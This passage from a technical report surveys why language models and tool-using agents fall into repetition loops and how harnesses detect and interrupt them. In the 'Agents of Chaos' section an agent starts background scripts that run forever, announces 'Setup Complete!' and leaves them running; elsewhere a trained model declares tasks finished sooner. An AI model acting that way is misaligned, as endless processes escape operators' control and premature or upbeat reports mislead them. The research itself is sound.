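Liquid AI stops this training when 35% of the chosen tokens have become more probable than the rejected one, because training for longer tended to degrade the model and often created new loops. Even a successful round can expose other tokens that start loops, so Liquid AI sometimes repeats the whole procedure.

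The training also changed which temperature worked best. Before this training, Liquid AI's early model scored higher as the temperature rose, because the model looped less. Afterwards, both of the company's test models did best close to greedy decoding and worse near temperature 1. Liquid AI suggests that high temperatures may have seemed to help reasoning models explore when their main effect was to prevent loops.

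## Repeated actions in tool-using agents

Penalties and training change which tokens a model writes. Repetition in a tool-using agent also depends on the harness, which determines what the model reads before each action.

### The agent cycle

At step t, the model receives a context Cₜ containing its instructions, the task and a record of the earlier steps. It writes an action aₜ, such as a database query. The harness runs the action, receives an observation oₜ, such as a table of results or an error message, and appends both to the context:

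Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

The symbol ⊕ means "followed by". The cycle continues until the model declares the task finished or the harness stops it.

The model, the tool or the harness can each introduce repetition. The model may do so by copying from the record of its earlier turns. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes models that imitate their own earlier responses as if they were examples to follow. In identical situations, a longer context made the imitation stronger.

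A tool's output may give the model no reason to change course. Both failed actions, such as trying a stuck joint in the Lockbox study, and successful ones may leave the observation unchanged. In October 2026, armincat, an engineer at the data company Funnel, reported that an agent based on the open model GLM-5.2 had run one successful database query 113 times in one task and another successful query 254 times in a different task. In one case, the agent was trying to get more data from a tool that only ever showed a preview of 20 rows. This is a single engineer's report, without published logs. armincat blamed the harness as much as the model, because the saved instructions referred to tables that did not exist and nothing limited repeated calls. Claude Opus 4.8 worked despite most of these faults. GLM-5.2 answered more than twice as fast per call as Claude, but it made 66% more tool calls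 and took 14% longer per task.

The harness can also repeat a request on its own. *When Agents Do Not Stop* reports 74 potential unbounded loops in the code of 6,549 agent projects. One program keeps requesting a plan from a model until it can parse the answer. If the prompt never changes and the model decodes greedily, such a program will loop forever after one answer it can't parse.

### How common repeated actions are

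Estimates vary widely because studies count different things. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined 42,807 runs of coding agents at Meta. It counted a loop when an agent repeated actions or reasoning with little or no progress, for example by making similar tool calls three or more times in a row. A general-purpose language model, prompted with examples, classified the runs and found loops in 5.21% of them. The rate was 2.18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.59% for the more expensive Claude Opus 4.5. Developers may have given Opus harder tasks, so the difference does not show that Opus is more prone to loops.

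Repeated commands are much more common than loops. According to *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), 28% of GPT-6 Astra's commands in the first 40 steps of long tasks repeated an earlier command, compared with 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of these repeats may be useful, since a programmer also reruns the same test after every change.

### Going in circles on Wikipedia

In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) measured how often models loop and how often they recover. A model starts on one Wikipedia page and has to reach another within 30 steps by following links. At each step, it sees the current page's title, the target, up to 50 links and a list of the pages it has visited. The shortest route takes three or four links in easy games, five or six in medium ones, and seven or eight in hard ones.

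A game contains a loop if the model visits any page more than once. The recovery rate is the share of those games that the model still wins:

| Model | Difficulty | Games with a loop | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Easy | 13% | 62% |
| Kimi K2 | Medium | 73% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Medium | 73% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hard | 86% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Hard | 92% | 12% |

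No model recovered more often than Opus 4.5 on hard games. (The paper also gives its rate as 1% in one place, but that would not fit its overall success rate of 18%.)

This broad definition of a loop includes even a single sensible step back from a dead end. As in the Lockbox study, failed runs also last longer, which leaves more time for repetition. But many models did get stuck. In hard games, Kimi K2 visited its most-visited page 6.2 times on average, and GPT-5 Nano 7.1 times.

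The models looped even though they had a list of the pages they had visited. In nearly all the looping games that Ziomek and colleagues inspected, Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5 wrote that they had returned to an earlier page, but noticing this only sometimes helped. In one game, Gemini 3 twice went from "Parthenon" to "Athens" for much the same reasons, then on step 26 wrote that it was in a loop, chose "Ephesus" instead and won.

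In another game, Gemini 3 was looking for the Indian village of Rojhuwas. From step 8 to step 30, apart from a few detours, it went back and forth between "Rewari", the district capital, and "Bawal", the subdistrict that contains the village. On each page, it argued that the other page was the most likely to list local villages. Either move would have been reasonable for an agent that had not just come from the other page.

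### Does recording a failure help?

Most harnesses record a failed call word for word, with its error message, on the assumption that the model will learn from the error. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this assumption on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

His measure is the corrective gain. If a is a call that fails in context C, and o is the resulting error message, the corrective gain is

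G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o))

Here π(a | C) is the probability that the model writes exactly the call a in context C. G is positive if recording the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the call, as intended, and negative if it makes a repeat more likely.

The models worked in a simulated office with twelve tools, including ones for files, contacts and calendars. To test every model on the same mistakes, Gumaan added predetermined errors to correct tool calls, such as find_contacts instead of find_contact, or a date in the wrong format.

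The gain was negative on average in all six models, and on at least 90% of each model's individual calls. The overall average was −17.4, which means that recording the failure made each token in a call about 2.8 times as likely on average.

Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong calls. Among these four, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the harness had recorded the failure. The correct call shares most of its tokens with the failed one, so it also became more likely, but by much less.

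Under greedy decoding, the models would have repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases on average, compared with none before the failure. The rate was 43% for the smallest model, SmolLM2-135M, and zero for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. The rate of zero before the failure is a result of the test's design, because Gumaan chose the wrong calls. When an agent makes the failed call itself, that call was usually already probable under the model, so a similar increase could do more harm.

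### Copying against understanding

A recorded failure affects the model in two ways. It puts the text of the call into the context, where the model can copy it, and it tells the model that the call failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, n, which only acknowledged the call:

copying effect = log π(a | C ⊕ (a, n)) − log π(a | C)

meaning effect = log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o)) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, n))

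The two add up to −G. For the office tools, copying accounted for 14.5 of the 17.4, or 83%. The error message, which should have made a repeat less likely, made it slightly more likely still, perhaps because it mentioned the tool and its arguments again.

In a second test, three of the models repaired short Python programs and received real error messages from the interpreter. These messages made the models slightly less likely to write the faulty program again, but the copying effect was typically about 60 times as large.

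Changing the wording of the error had no measurable effect on the probability of a repeat, even when the message named the argument the model should have used. Quoting the failed call again in the message, as many programs do, roughly doubled that probability. When the same call had failed twice, the log-probability of writing it again rose by a further 3.3. The same self-reinforcement occurs in ordinary text.

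### Four changes to the harness

If copying causes the problem, the remedy is to keep the failed call out of the context or to stop the model from writing it. Gumaan compared four changes:

- **Description:** the harness replaces the call with a short note, such as that an argument was badly formatted.
- **Ban:** the record stays as it is, but the model cannot write a call that has already failed. The program blocks only the last token, and only after the model has written all the others, because a corrected call often begins in the same way.
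- **Instruction:** the prompt tells the model not to repeat a failed call.
- **Deletion:** the harness removes the failed attempt, and the model tries again from the earlier context.

On fixed calls, the description removed 76% of the harmful effect. A note saying only that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the description's wording hardly mattered. The instruction had no measurable effect.

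Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task:

| Harness | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard record | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Ban | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |
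| Deletion | 33% | 80% | 67% |

With so few tasks, many of these differences could be due to chance. The increase in repetition under deletion and the decrease under the ban are clear, but the decrease under the instruction is not.

Deletion did worst because it returned the model to context C, where a greedy model writes the same failed call again. This is the finite-state argument with a loop of length one. The 80% figure is close to the maximum, since even a run in which the same call fails five times contains only four repeats.

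Random sampling would change this result. Suppose a model chooses the failed call with probability 0.6 each time it returns to context C. The chance that three retries all repeat it is 0.6³, or about 22%. Deletion might then do better than the standard record, which makes a repeat more likely after each failure. Gumaan did not test this.

He concludes that a greedy agent's context has to change after a failure, and that the change must be something other than the failed call. LoopGuard, which deletes repeated text from a model's cache, partly meets this condition because the shortened context differs from the one in which the loop began.

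### Evidence from larger models

The largest model tested had 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Within each model family, the harmful effect was weaker in larger models because they copied less, not because they used the error message better. On a line fitted to all six models, the effect reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Gumaan does not treat this as a prediction, because leaving out a single model can move the figure to as low as 20 billion or as high as 79 billion.

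Larger models correct many of their mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors by agents that operated computers and websites. In desktop tasks, the agents recovered without help from 54.8% of their errors, usually within two steps. The rate was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60.9% for Kimi K2.5 and 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On websites, an agent based on GPT-5 recovered from 32.8% of its errors, in a median of three steps.

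Agents that had already recovered from one error later recovered from 76.0% of errors of the same type and 47.5% of errors of other types. Duan, Jia and colleagues suggest that the agents reused what had worked. But some types of error are easier to correct than others, so an agent that has recovered from one type is likely to recover from it again even without reusing what worked.

Other results show that model size alone does not prevent repetition. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested four models on questions that required database queries or searches. When choosing one call at a time, Gemini 3 Flash repeated a call with the same arguments on up to 45.5% of the questions in a dataset, often immediately after the harness reported a failure. When the researchers made the search tool less reliable, the figure rose to 66.9%. GPT-5 mini reached 39.5% on one dataset, but GPT-4.1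 mini and Qwen3-235B, which do not reason at length before answering, stayed below 3% on every dataset.

The tendency to stick with earlier choices may also go beyond copying text. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) found that research agents reinforce their previous decisions, right or wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled cases in which a model's earlier errors lead to further ones. The researchers note that these judgements are subjective.

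The strongest current models rarely get stuck permanently on short tasks. In *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 334 text-based household, navigation and cooking tasks. None of these studies of larger models measured corrective gain, so it is unknown whether recording a failed call still makes such models more likely to repeat it.

### Why less repetition does not always bring success

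Runs with loops fail more often than runs without them. *DeLoop* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its runs with loops and 12% of those without. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 85% and 68%. But a hard task can cause both the loop and the failure, in which case preventing the loop would not make the task easier.

Yu and colleagues tested this directly with Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of allowed actions without writing out any reasoning. On 100 navigation tasks, Jev often kept choosing the same action in the same situation. The researchers tried two ways of blocking an action once Jev had taken it twice in that situation, and compared them with letting a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, take over for up to two actions:

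| Method | Third or later repeats | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 5,462 | 39% |
| Take Jev's next-best action | 42 | 62% |
| Remove the action and ask Jev again | 37 | 62% |
| Let the language model take over briefly | 282 | 97% |

Blocking repeated actions eliminated over 99% of them, and success rose considerably. The language model left more repetition but solved far more tasks because it could determine what to do next.

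The ban may not help an agent that has no better action to try, as Gumaan's small model shows. In one task, the model had to save a number to a file and, without the ban, wrote the same faulty call five times. With the ban, it kept the faulty call but added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, a different one almost every time. The exact repeats disappeared, but the task still failed. Across all tasks, 18% of the model's actions were ordinary sentences instead of calls, such as an announcement that it had cancelled a meeting, and no change to the record of failures would correct that.

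Conversely, the instruction not to repeat calls raised success by four tasks out of 24 without clearly reducing repetition. Gumaan offers no firm explanation.

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* provides a comparison with larger models. Instead of choosing one call at a time, the agent wrote a complete plan and revised the rest of it only when a call failed. This greatly reduced repetition, but accuracy did not always follow:

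| Model and dataset | Questions with repeated calls: step by step | Questions with repeated calls: full plan | Accuracy: step by step | Accuracy: full plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, GraphQ | 35.8% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GrailQA | 29.3% | 1.9% | 69.1% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, HotpotQA | 45.5% | 5.9% | 51.9% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, HotpotQA | 39.5% | 6.3% | 59.3% | 60.5% |

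Gemini 3 Flash gained more than 15 points on GraphQ and GrailQA, which require querying a structured database, but neither model gained more than 3 points on HotpotQA, which requires searching Wikipedia. A single repeated call is enough to count in this table, and many of those repeats may have done little more than slow the agent down.

Preventing repetition can also do damage if some actions are irreversible. In the 100 cooking games that Yu and colleagues used, an agent can ruin an ingredient and lose. Jev alone won 54 games, ran out of steps in 43 and lost 3 through an irreversible mistake. When the harness replaced repeated actions with Jev's next-best choice, Jev won 66 games and ran out of steps in 21, but it lost 13 through irreversible mistakes.

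## Detecting loops and interrupting them

A harness has to detect a loop before it can block the repeated action or bring in another model. Detectors range from a count of steps to a classifier that reads the model's internal state. The more elaborate ones catch loops that simple ones miss, but they need access to the model's probabilities or internal state, which commercial services often do not expose.

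### Step limits, and programs without one

A limit on the number of steps ends every loop, even one without visible repetition, but it does not distinguish loops from long tasks. If an agent with a limit of 100 steps starts looping at step 12, it wastes the remaining 88. A higher limit rarely helps an agent that is stuck. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) tested small open models that operate a desktop computer from screenshots. Doubling the limit from 50 to 100 steps raised the success rate of one model, Qwen3-VL-30B, only from 35.3% to 35.4%.

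The main frameworks for building agents offer step limits, but developers can omit them or put them in the wrong place. *When Agents Do Not Stop* measured how often this happens. Its program, IAL-Scan, reads source code without running it and builds a graph of a project's loops, model calls, tool calls and limits. It looks for cycles that can keep calling a model or adding to the history, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. It found 340 candidates in 6,549 Python projects. GPT-5.5 discarded the likely false alarms, which left 74. The researchers confirmed 68 of these by hand, in 47 projects.

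The most common faults were retries without a limit (17 cases), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between several agents (14). A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty answer by adding "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calling the model again, until it gets a non-empty answer. A limit on an inner loop does not prevent such faults. If an agent is limited to ten turns but an outer loop restarts it whenever an evaluator rejects its answer, the total number of turns is still unbounded.

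Only 0.7% of the projects had a confirmed fault. The true share is probably higher, because IAL-Scan covers eight frameworks and the researchers found seven cases it missed. But a program without a limit may never have looped. IAL-Scan also does not look for agents that waste steps within a limit.

### Comparing each action with recent ones

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that kept trying to read a file that did not exist. Its step limits were too coarse to catch this, so its developers added a check based on hashes, which are short codes computed from each call's tool name and arguments. Identical calls always have the same hash, and different calls almost never do.

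Let hₜ be the hash of call t. The rule counts how many of the last W calls, including the current one, have the same hash:

nₜ = |{ i : t − W < i ≤ t and hᵢ = hₜ }|

It raises an alarm when nₜ reaches a threshold r. The coding agent uses W = 20 and r = 3. With a window of W = 5, a short history looks like this:

| Step | Call | Hash | Count in the last five calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read config.yml | a1 | 1 |
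| 2 | search for "config" | b7 | 1 |
| 3 | read config.yml | a1 | 2 |
| 4 | list the folder /app | c4 | 1 |
| 5 | read config.yml | a1 | 3: alarm |

The window limits how long a loop the rule can detect. In a loop of k different calls, each call recurs every k steps, so r occurrences span (r − 1)k + 1 steps. With W = 20 and r = 3, the rule detects only loops of up to nine calls.

OpenRouter's *doom loop detection*, part of a toolkit for building agents, instead keeps a running count of identical calls to each tool. Five identical calls in a single turn count as one, because the model has not yet seen the result. Calls to other tools do not reset the count, but a change of inputs does. The count therefore never builds up when an agent uses one tool to open page A, then page B, then page A again, although the hash rule would catch this. Gemini 3 moved between "Rewari" and "Bawal" in this way.

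Lee and Choi's detector looks for loops by checking whether the latest actions repeat a pattern of two to four steps. It counts two clicks as the same action if they land close together on the screen.

### Checking whether anything has changed

An agent waiting for a job to finish may send the same status request three times and read "40% done", "55% done" and "71% done". The hash rule raises a false alarm on the third request. *DeLoop* avoids this by counting a repeated call as a loop only if it returns exactly the same result.

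This test still fails if a healthy job reports only "running" each time. It can also miss a real loop if every error message includes the current time, because no two results are then identical. *Tool-loop detection*, from the documentation of the open agent program OpenClaw, describes a partial solution. The program ignores details such as running time and process numbers when it compares the results of commands. It also has a separate detector for tools that normally poll, and its default settings allow ten repeats before a warning and twenty before a block.

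A detector that waits too long to raise an alarm wastes steps, but one that raises it too soon interrupts useful work. When Lee and Choi required three similar actions before an alarm, their method raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B from 32.8% to 34.8%. When they required two, the rate was only 33.0%. To reduce false alarms, their harness also asks the model whether it is stuck, without showing it the detector's evidence, which could bias the answer.

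Exact comparison also misses an agent that tries the same idea in new words. An agent might search for "reset admin password", then "admin password recovery", then "how to recover admin login", and get the same useless page each time, but the three searches have different hashes. *Module loop_detect*, a software library's documentation page on Docs.rs, lists two remedies, which are to strip flags and quotation marks from commands before comparing them and to raise an alarm when different commands keep producing the same output. The second would catch the three searches. The *agent stuck detector* in OpenHands, a widely used coding agent, compares the agent's stated thought as well as its action, so rewording the thought may be enough to hide a repeated command.

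Two agents can also pass a task back and forth without either repeating itself. Suppose a planner sends a task to a programmer, who returns it with a question, and the planner sends it back with a slightly different description. Each agent has done something reasonable. A limit on the number of handovers would end this loop, but it has to apply to the whole conversation, not to each agent separately.

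### Falling entropy before a loop

A detector that looks for repetition can react only after a loop has begun. Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, found an earlier sign in agents that work at a command line. They measured the entropy of each action from the probabilities of its tokens. In runs that ended in a loop, this entropy fell as the actions became more predictable, and it diverged from that of normal runs tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began.

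The team detects the change during a run by comparing the entropy of recent actions with values from runs without loops, using a Mann–Whitney U test. The test pairs each recent value with each normal value and counts the pairs in which the recent one is lower. Suppose the last four actions had entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and five normal actions had 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2. The recent value is lower in 19 of the 20 pairs. If both groups came from the same distribution, the count would typically be about 10, and a count of 19 or more would occur by chance in 2 of 126 cases, or 1.6%.

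That probability is too optimistic for a running agent. The test assumes independent values, but consecutive actions resemble each other, and a harness that repeats the test every turn has many chances to raise a false alarm. Low entropy can also mean that an agent is doing routine work well. The signal is therefore better for triggering a mild intervention than for ending a run.

### A classifier on the model's internal state

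*Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) detects loops in a chain of thought from the model's internal state. It splits the text into chunks at blank lines. The researchers labeled a chunk as repetitive if a small language model rated it at least 99% similar to an earlier one. This comparison is too slow to run while a model is writing, so they used the labels to train a linear classifier to replace it. At each blank line, the classifier takes the model's internal state h, a long list of numbers, and computes a weighted sum w·h + b. A high value means that the chunk probably belongs to a loop.

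The training data came from 1,000 chains of thought per model. Xie and colleagues found where several repetitive chunks first appeared in a row in each chain, and labelled everything after that point as part of the loop. On new problems, the classifier for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B classified 90% to 94% of chunks correctly under greedy decoding, and 78% to 94% at a temperature of 0.6.

When the classifier flags two chunks in a row, the program cuts the text there, adds a prompt to finish the answer and allows the model a fixed number of further tokens. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, this saved many tokens:

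| Model | Temperature | Average length: before | Average length: after | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0 | 23,449 | 10,004 | 32.8% | 31.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0 | 12,974 | 6,027 | 44.9% | 42.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0 | 11,969 | 7,292 | 38.9% | 38.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.6 | 6,201 | 5,345 | 43.4% | 43.4% |

The method shortens failed responses but makes few of them correct. A higher temperature also achieves much of the same reduction. Without the classifier, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B generated about as much text at a temperature of 0.6 as it did with the classifier under greedy decoding.

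Labeling everything after the cutting point as repetitive is also less accurate at temperature 0.6. On problems from the 2025 AIME, only 14% of the chunks after that point were repetitive, compared with 82% under greedy decoding. The model had usually escaped the loop by itself, so cutting there can remove useful reasoning. Xie and colleagues describe the models as "self-aware" because their internal state differs in a loop. The classifier shows that this state contains information about the loop, but a model that repeats itself until it reaches its limit is evidently not using that information.

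### Warning the agent or blocking the action

Once a detector has raised an alarm, the harness has several options. Each has a cost, and each can lead straight back into the loop:

| Response | Cost | When the loop starts again |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | The task remains unfinished | A retry begins from the same context with greedy decoding |
| Ask a person | Delay and someone's attention | The reply contains no new information |
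| Raise the temperature | More mistakes in exact commands | The probable actions are all variants of the same one |
| Rewrite the history | An extra model call and lost details | The new history omits what the agent has tried |
| Return to an earlier state | Lost work, while sent emails stay sent | The model sees the same context and chooses the same action |
| Change the model | A higher price per step | The new model copies the repetition in the history |

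A simpler option is to add a warning to the context. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent that analyses genetic sequencing data with open models, which tend to repeat a tool call when they should finish. Its harness detects the repetition and adds an instruction to write a summary, which stopped the loop in 12 of 14 cases.

Lee and Choi had much less success with a warning that described the loop and told the model to change its approach. Qwen3-VL-30B repeated exactly the same action in 61.5% of cases and failed in 92.8%. The models in RADAgent only had to stop, whereas the desktop agent had to find a different approach, which probably explains most of the difference.

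Blocking the repeated call does not give the agent a new approach either. *DeLoop* tested this on CodeGym, a set of programming problems that an agent solves through tool calls. With exact repeats blocked, Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat an earlier call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block, and its success rate stayed at about 25%. OpenRouter warns that if a harness blocks a call but never stops the run, a model can keep retrying that call indefinitely.

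Lee and Choi combine a block with random sampling. After an alarm, their harness samples four possible actions at a temperature of 1, discards any that match the loop, and lets the model choose among the rest. In one case, an agent kept pressing the paste shortcut although the clipboard was empty, and one of the sampled alternatives was to type the web address directly. This method raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate by two points.

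The four samples often lack variety. All four differed after 47.7% of alarms, but after 83.9% they were all the same type of action, such as clicks in different places. The method also needs the detector. When the harness sampled several candidates on every step instead of only after alarms, the success rate of Qwen3-VL-30B fell from 35.3% to 23.5%.

### Raising the temperature or summarising the history

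Duan, Shieh and colleagues compared two responses to falling entropy. One raises the temperature for the next actions, and the other replaces the history with a summary. Both reduced the share of runs that ended in a loop:

| Model | No intervention | Adaptive temperature | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Raising the temperature prevented more loops than summaries did in both models, but most loops remained. Duan, Shieh and colleagues still prefer summaries for strong models, because they are more stable and preserve accuracy better. A higher temperature also disturbs choices the model would have got right, which are more numerous in a strong model, and it leaves the repetitive history in place. A summary removes the repetition and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but it depends on the model to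 describe its own situation correctly. Developers who use a service with a fixed temperature can only use summaries.

*DeLoop*'s results seem to contradict this preference. On CodeGym, Qwen3-8B repeated a call and got the same result in 29.0% of tasks when it kept its full history, and in 57.3% when the harness summarised the history at 4,096 tokens. To find out why, the researchers removed the record of the agent's last completed action at 300 points in its runs. The chance that the agent would immediately repeat that action rose from 3.3% to 48.8%.

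The timing of the summary probably explains much of the conflict. The harness in *DeLoop* summarises whenever the history becomes too long, which also deletes useful records from runs that are going well. Duan, Shieh and colleagues summarise when a loop seems likely, by which point more of the history is repetitive. LoopGuard worked far better when it deleted text only after detecting a loop.

A good summary should therefore leave out the repeated text but keep the fact that an action failed. Even this is not always enough, since summaries with an explicit list of earlier actions still led to loops in 52.0% to 62.7% of the CodeGym tasks. After shortening an overlong history, OpenClaw checks the next three calls and ends the run if all three are identical and return the same result.

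### Going back or changing the model

Returning to an earlier state removes all the repeated text, but under greedy decoding something else must also change to keep the loop from recurring, as Gumaan's test of deleting failed attempts showed. Word Salad Chopper changes the context by adding a prompt after the cut, but Xie and colleagues report that some responses start to loop again.

Changing the model works best if the new one can identify the next step, as the language model that briefly took over from Jev usually could. OpenRouter's toolkit can use a stronger model for a single turn and then switch back, which keeps the extra cost low. The toolkit also limits how often this can happen. But a stronger model can also copy a loop already in the context, as Qwen3-8B did when it took over from its student, so the harness should switch early or remove the repetition first.

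A detector can also supply training data after a run ends. *DeLoop* uses each detected repeat as an example of what not to do, and the agent's next non-repeating action as the better choice. Training Qwen3-8B on 8,000 such pairs reduced its loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate hardly changed, at 25.9%, possibly in part because the model learned to give up sooner. At points where it had previously looped, it declared the task finished 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the same method cut the loop rate from 38.5% to 12.9% and raised the success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%.

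## Safety: unpredictable behaviour against getting stuck

Several ways of interrupting a loop make the agent's next action random. This is a drawback where a wrong action can do damage, so designers of safety-critical systems often prefer a deterministic agent, even though it may get stuck.

### The case for a deterministic agent

*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) calls stochastic controllers undesirable in practice because they lack robustness, safety and traceability. It names self-driving cars, industrial plants and robots as uses for which random policies typically fall short of the required standards. Testing a deterministic controller once on an input shows what it will do whenever that input recurs. After an accident, investigators can feed it the recorded inputs and reproduce its decisions.

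Training still needs randomness, so engineers commonly train with noise and deploy without it. During training, the agent executes

a = μ(s) + ε

where μ(s) is the deterministic policy's action in state s and ε is a random number that averages zero. For deployment, engineers set ε to zero. The amount of training noise involves a trade-off. With less noise, the policy that training improves is closer to the one that engineers will deploy, but learning is slower and can stop at a poor solution.

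Montenegro and colleagues prove that this procedure approaches the best deterministic policy under certain assumptions, one of which is that the agent sees the full state. The agent in the corridor with the reversed cell does not see the full state. If it always takes the best policy's more probable action, it never reaches the goal, so removing the randomness can make a working agent loop.

### Rare harmful actions

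Suppose a random policy takes a harmful action with probability p = 1/10,000 on each step, independently of the other steps. The probability of at least one harmful action in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Steps | Chance of at least one harmful action |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

A hundred copies of the agent that take 100 steps each also have a combined risk of 63%. To keep the risk over 10,000 steps below 1%, p would have to be about one in a million.

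Rare actions are hard to find by testing. If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring at each step, a trial of 1,000 steps would miss it about nine times out of ten, and engineers would need about 30,000 steps for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to estimate such risks for language models from a smaller test. If query i produces the harmful behaviour with probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one query produces it is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), and much of that risk often comes from the few queries with the highest pᵢ. They therefore measure pᵢ for a small set of queries and extrapolate from the ten highest values. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

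Whether a deterministic agent fails depends only on its input. If it acts harmfully in one of every 10,000 situations, and each step brings a new situation at random, the risk of at least one harmful action over 10,000 steps is about 63%, the same as for a randomized agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting harmfully at each step. Determinism helps when situations recur, because the agent will repeat any safe response it gave to the same input in testing.

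Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues measured failures of this kind, including degenerate repetition, in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). They used greedy decoding throughout, so chance affected only which prompt the model received. Their method, RareTrap, generates random prompts, keeps those with the worst responses, varies them, and repeats this until it reaches the severe cases. Multiplying together the shares of prompts that pass each stage gives the probability of a severe case. If 10% pass each of four stages, for example, the probability is 1 in 10,000. They found a risk of excessive output in all 12 models they tested. They caution that the probabilities apply to their artificial prompts and do not estimate how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

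### Faults that return every time

The main argument against determinism is that a deterministic system repeats its faults on every retry and in every copy. For example, a random agent with a 10% chance of failing any task on each attempt leaves only 0.1% of tasks unsolved after three attempts, while a deterministic agent that fails 10% of tasks will fail the same ones however often it tries. If a company gives one task to 1,000 copies of each agent, about 100 copies of the random agent will fail, but the deterministic copies will either all fail or all succeed.

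Real agents fall between these extremes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems. With one of their two harnesses, the average success rates were:

| Model | Developer's recommended temperature | Success at that temperature | Success at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 34.4% | 19.2% |
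| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 23.9% | 22.3% |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 34.9% | 35.4% |

Greedy decoding lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 15 points and made no clear difference to the other two. The study did not count loops, so they are only one possible reason for the drop.

At temperature 1, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts. If every problem had the same 34.4% chance of success on each attempt, the figure would be 88%. Many problems therefore remained out of reach despite the randomness.

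### What a loop can cost

A loop that only reads data wastes time and money. The agent that ran one database query 254 times did no other harm, but sending a payment or an email 254 times would have.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tried to provoke loops in deployed agents. Over two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with agents that ran on OpenClaw and had email, a chat service and a command line on their own virtual machines. The study of loops involved two agents called Ash and Flux, both based on the open model Kimi K2.5. A researcher who did not own them made four attempts:

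- **Watching files:** Ash checked for recently changed files, waited about three minutes, and stopped correctly.
- **Watching a file that it also had to change:** Ash started two background scripts that would run forever and reported "Setup Complete!" When asked about doing the same for ten files, it correctly listed the problems but left the scripts running.
- **Comparing notes:** Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself. The confusion lasted about six minutes and ended without help.
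- **Relaying messages:** The researcher told each agent to answer every message from the other with its thoughts and a further question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Flux also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

The nine-day exchange used few tokens, under 7,000 a day, and the agents were following instructions with no end point. They also designed a protocol for working together, so the exchange was not pure repetition.

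The background scripts are more worrying because they loop outside the model. A higher temperature cannot stop them, and a detector that compares tool calls receives only the single successful call that started each script. The harness or the operating system has to limit such processes by giving each one an expiry time.

### Unpredictable does not mean unrepeatable

Traceability requires that investigators can repeat a run, which they can do even if nobody could have predicted it. A computer's random numbers normally come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Many programs that run language models choose each token by the rule

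token = argmaxᵢ (zᵢ + T·gᵢ)

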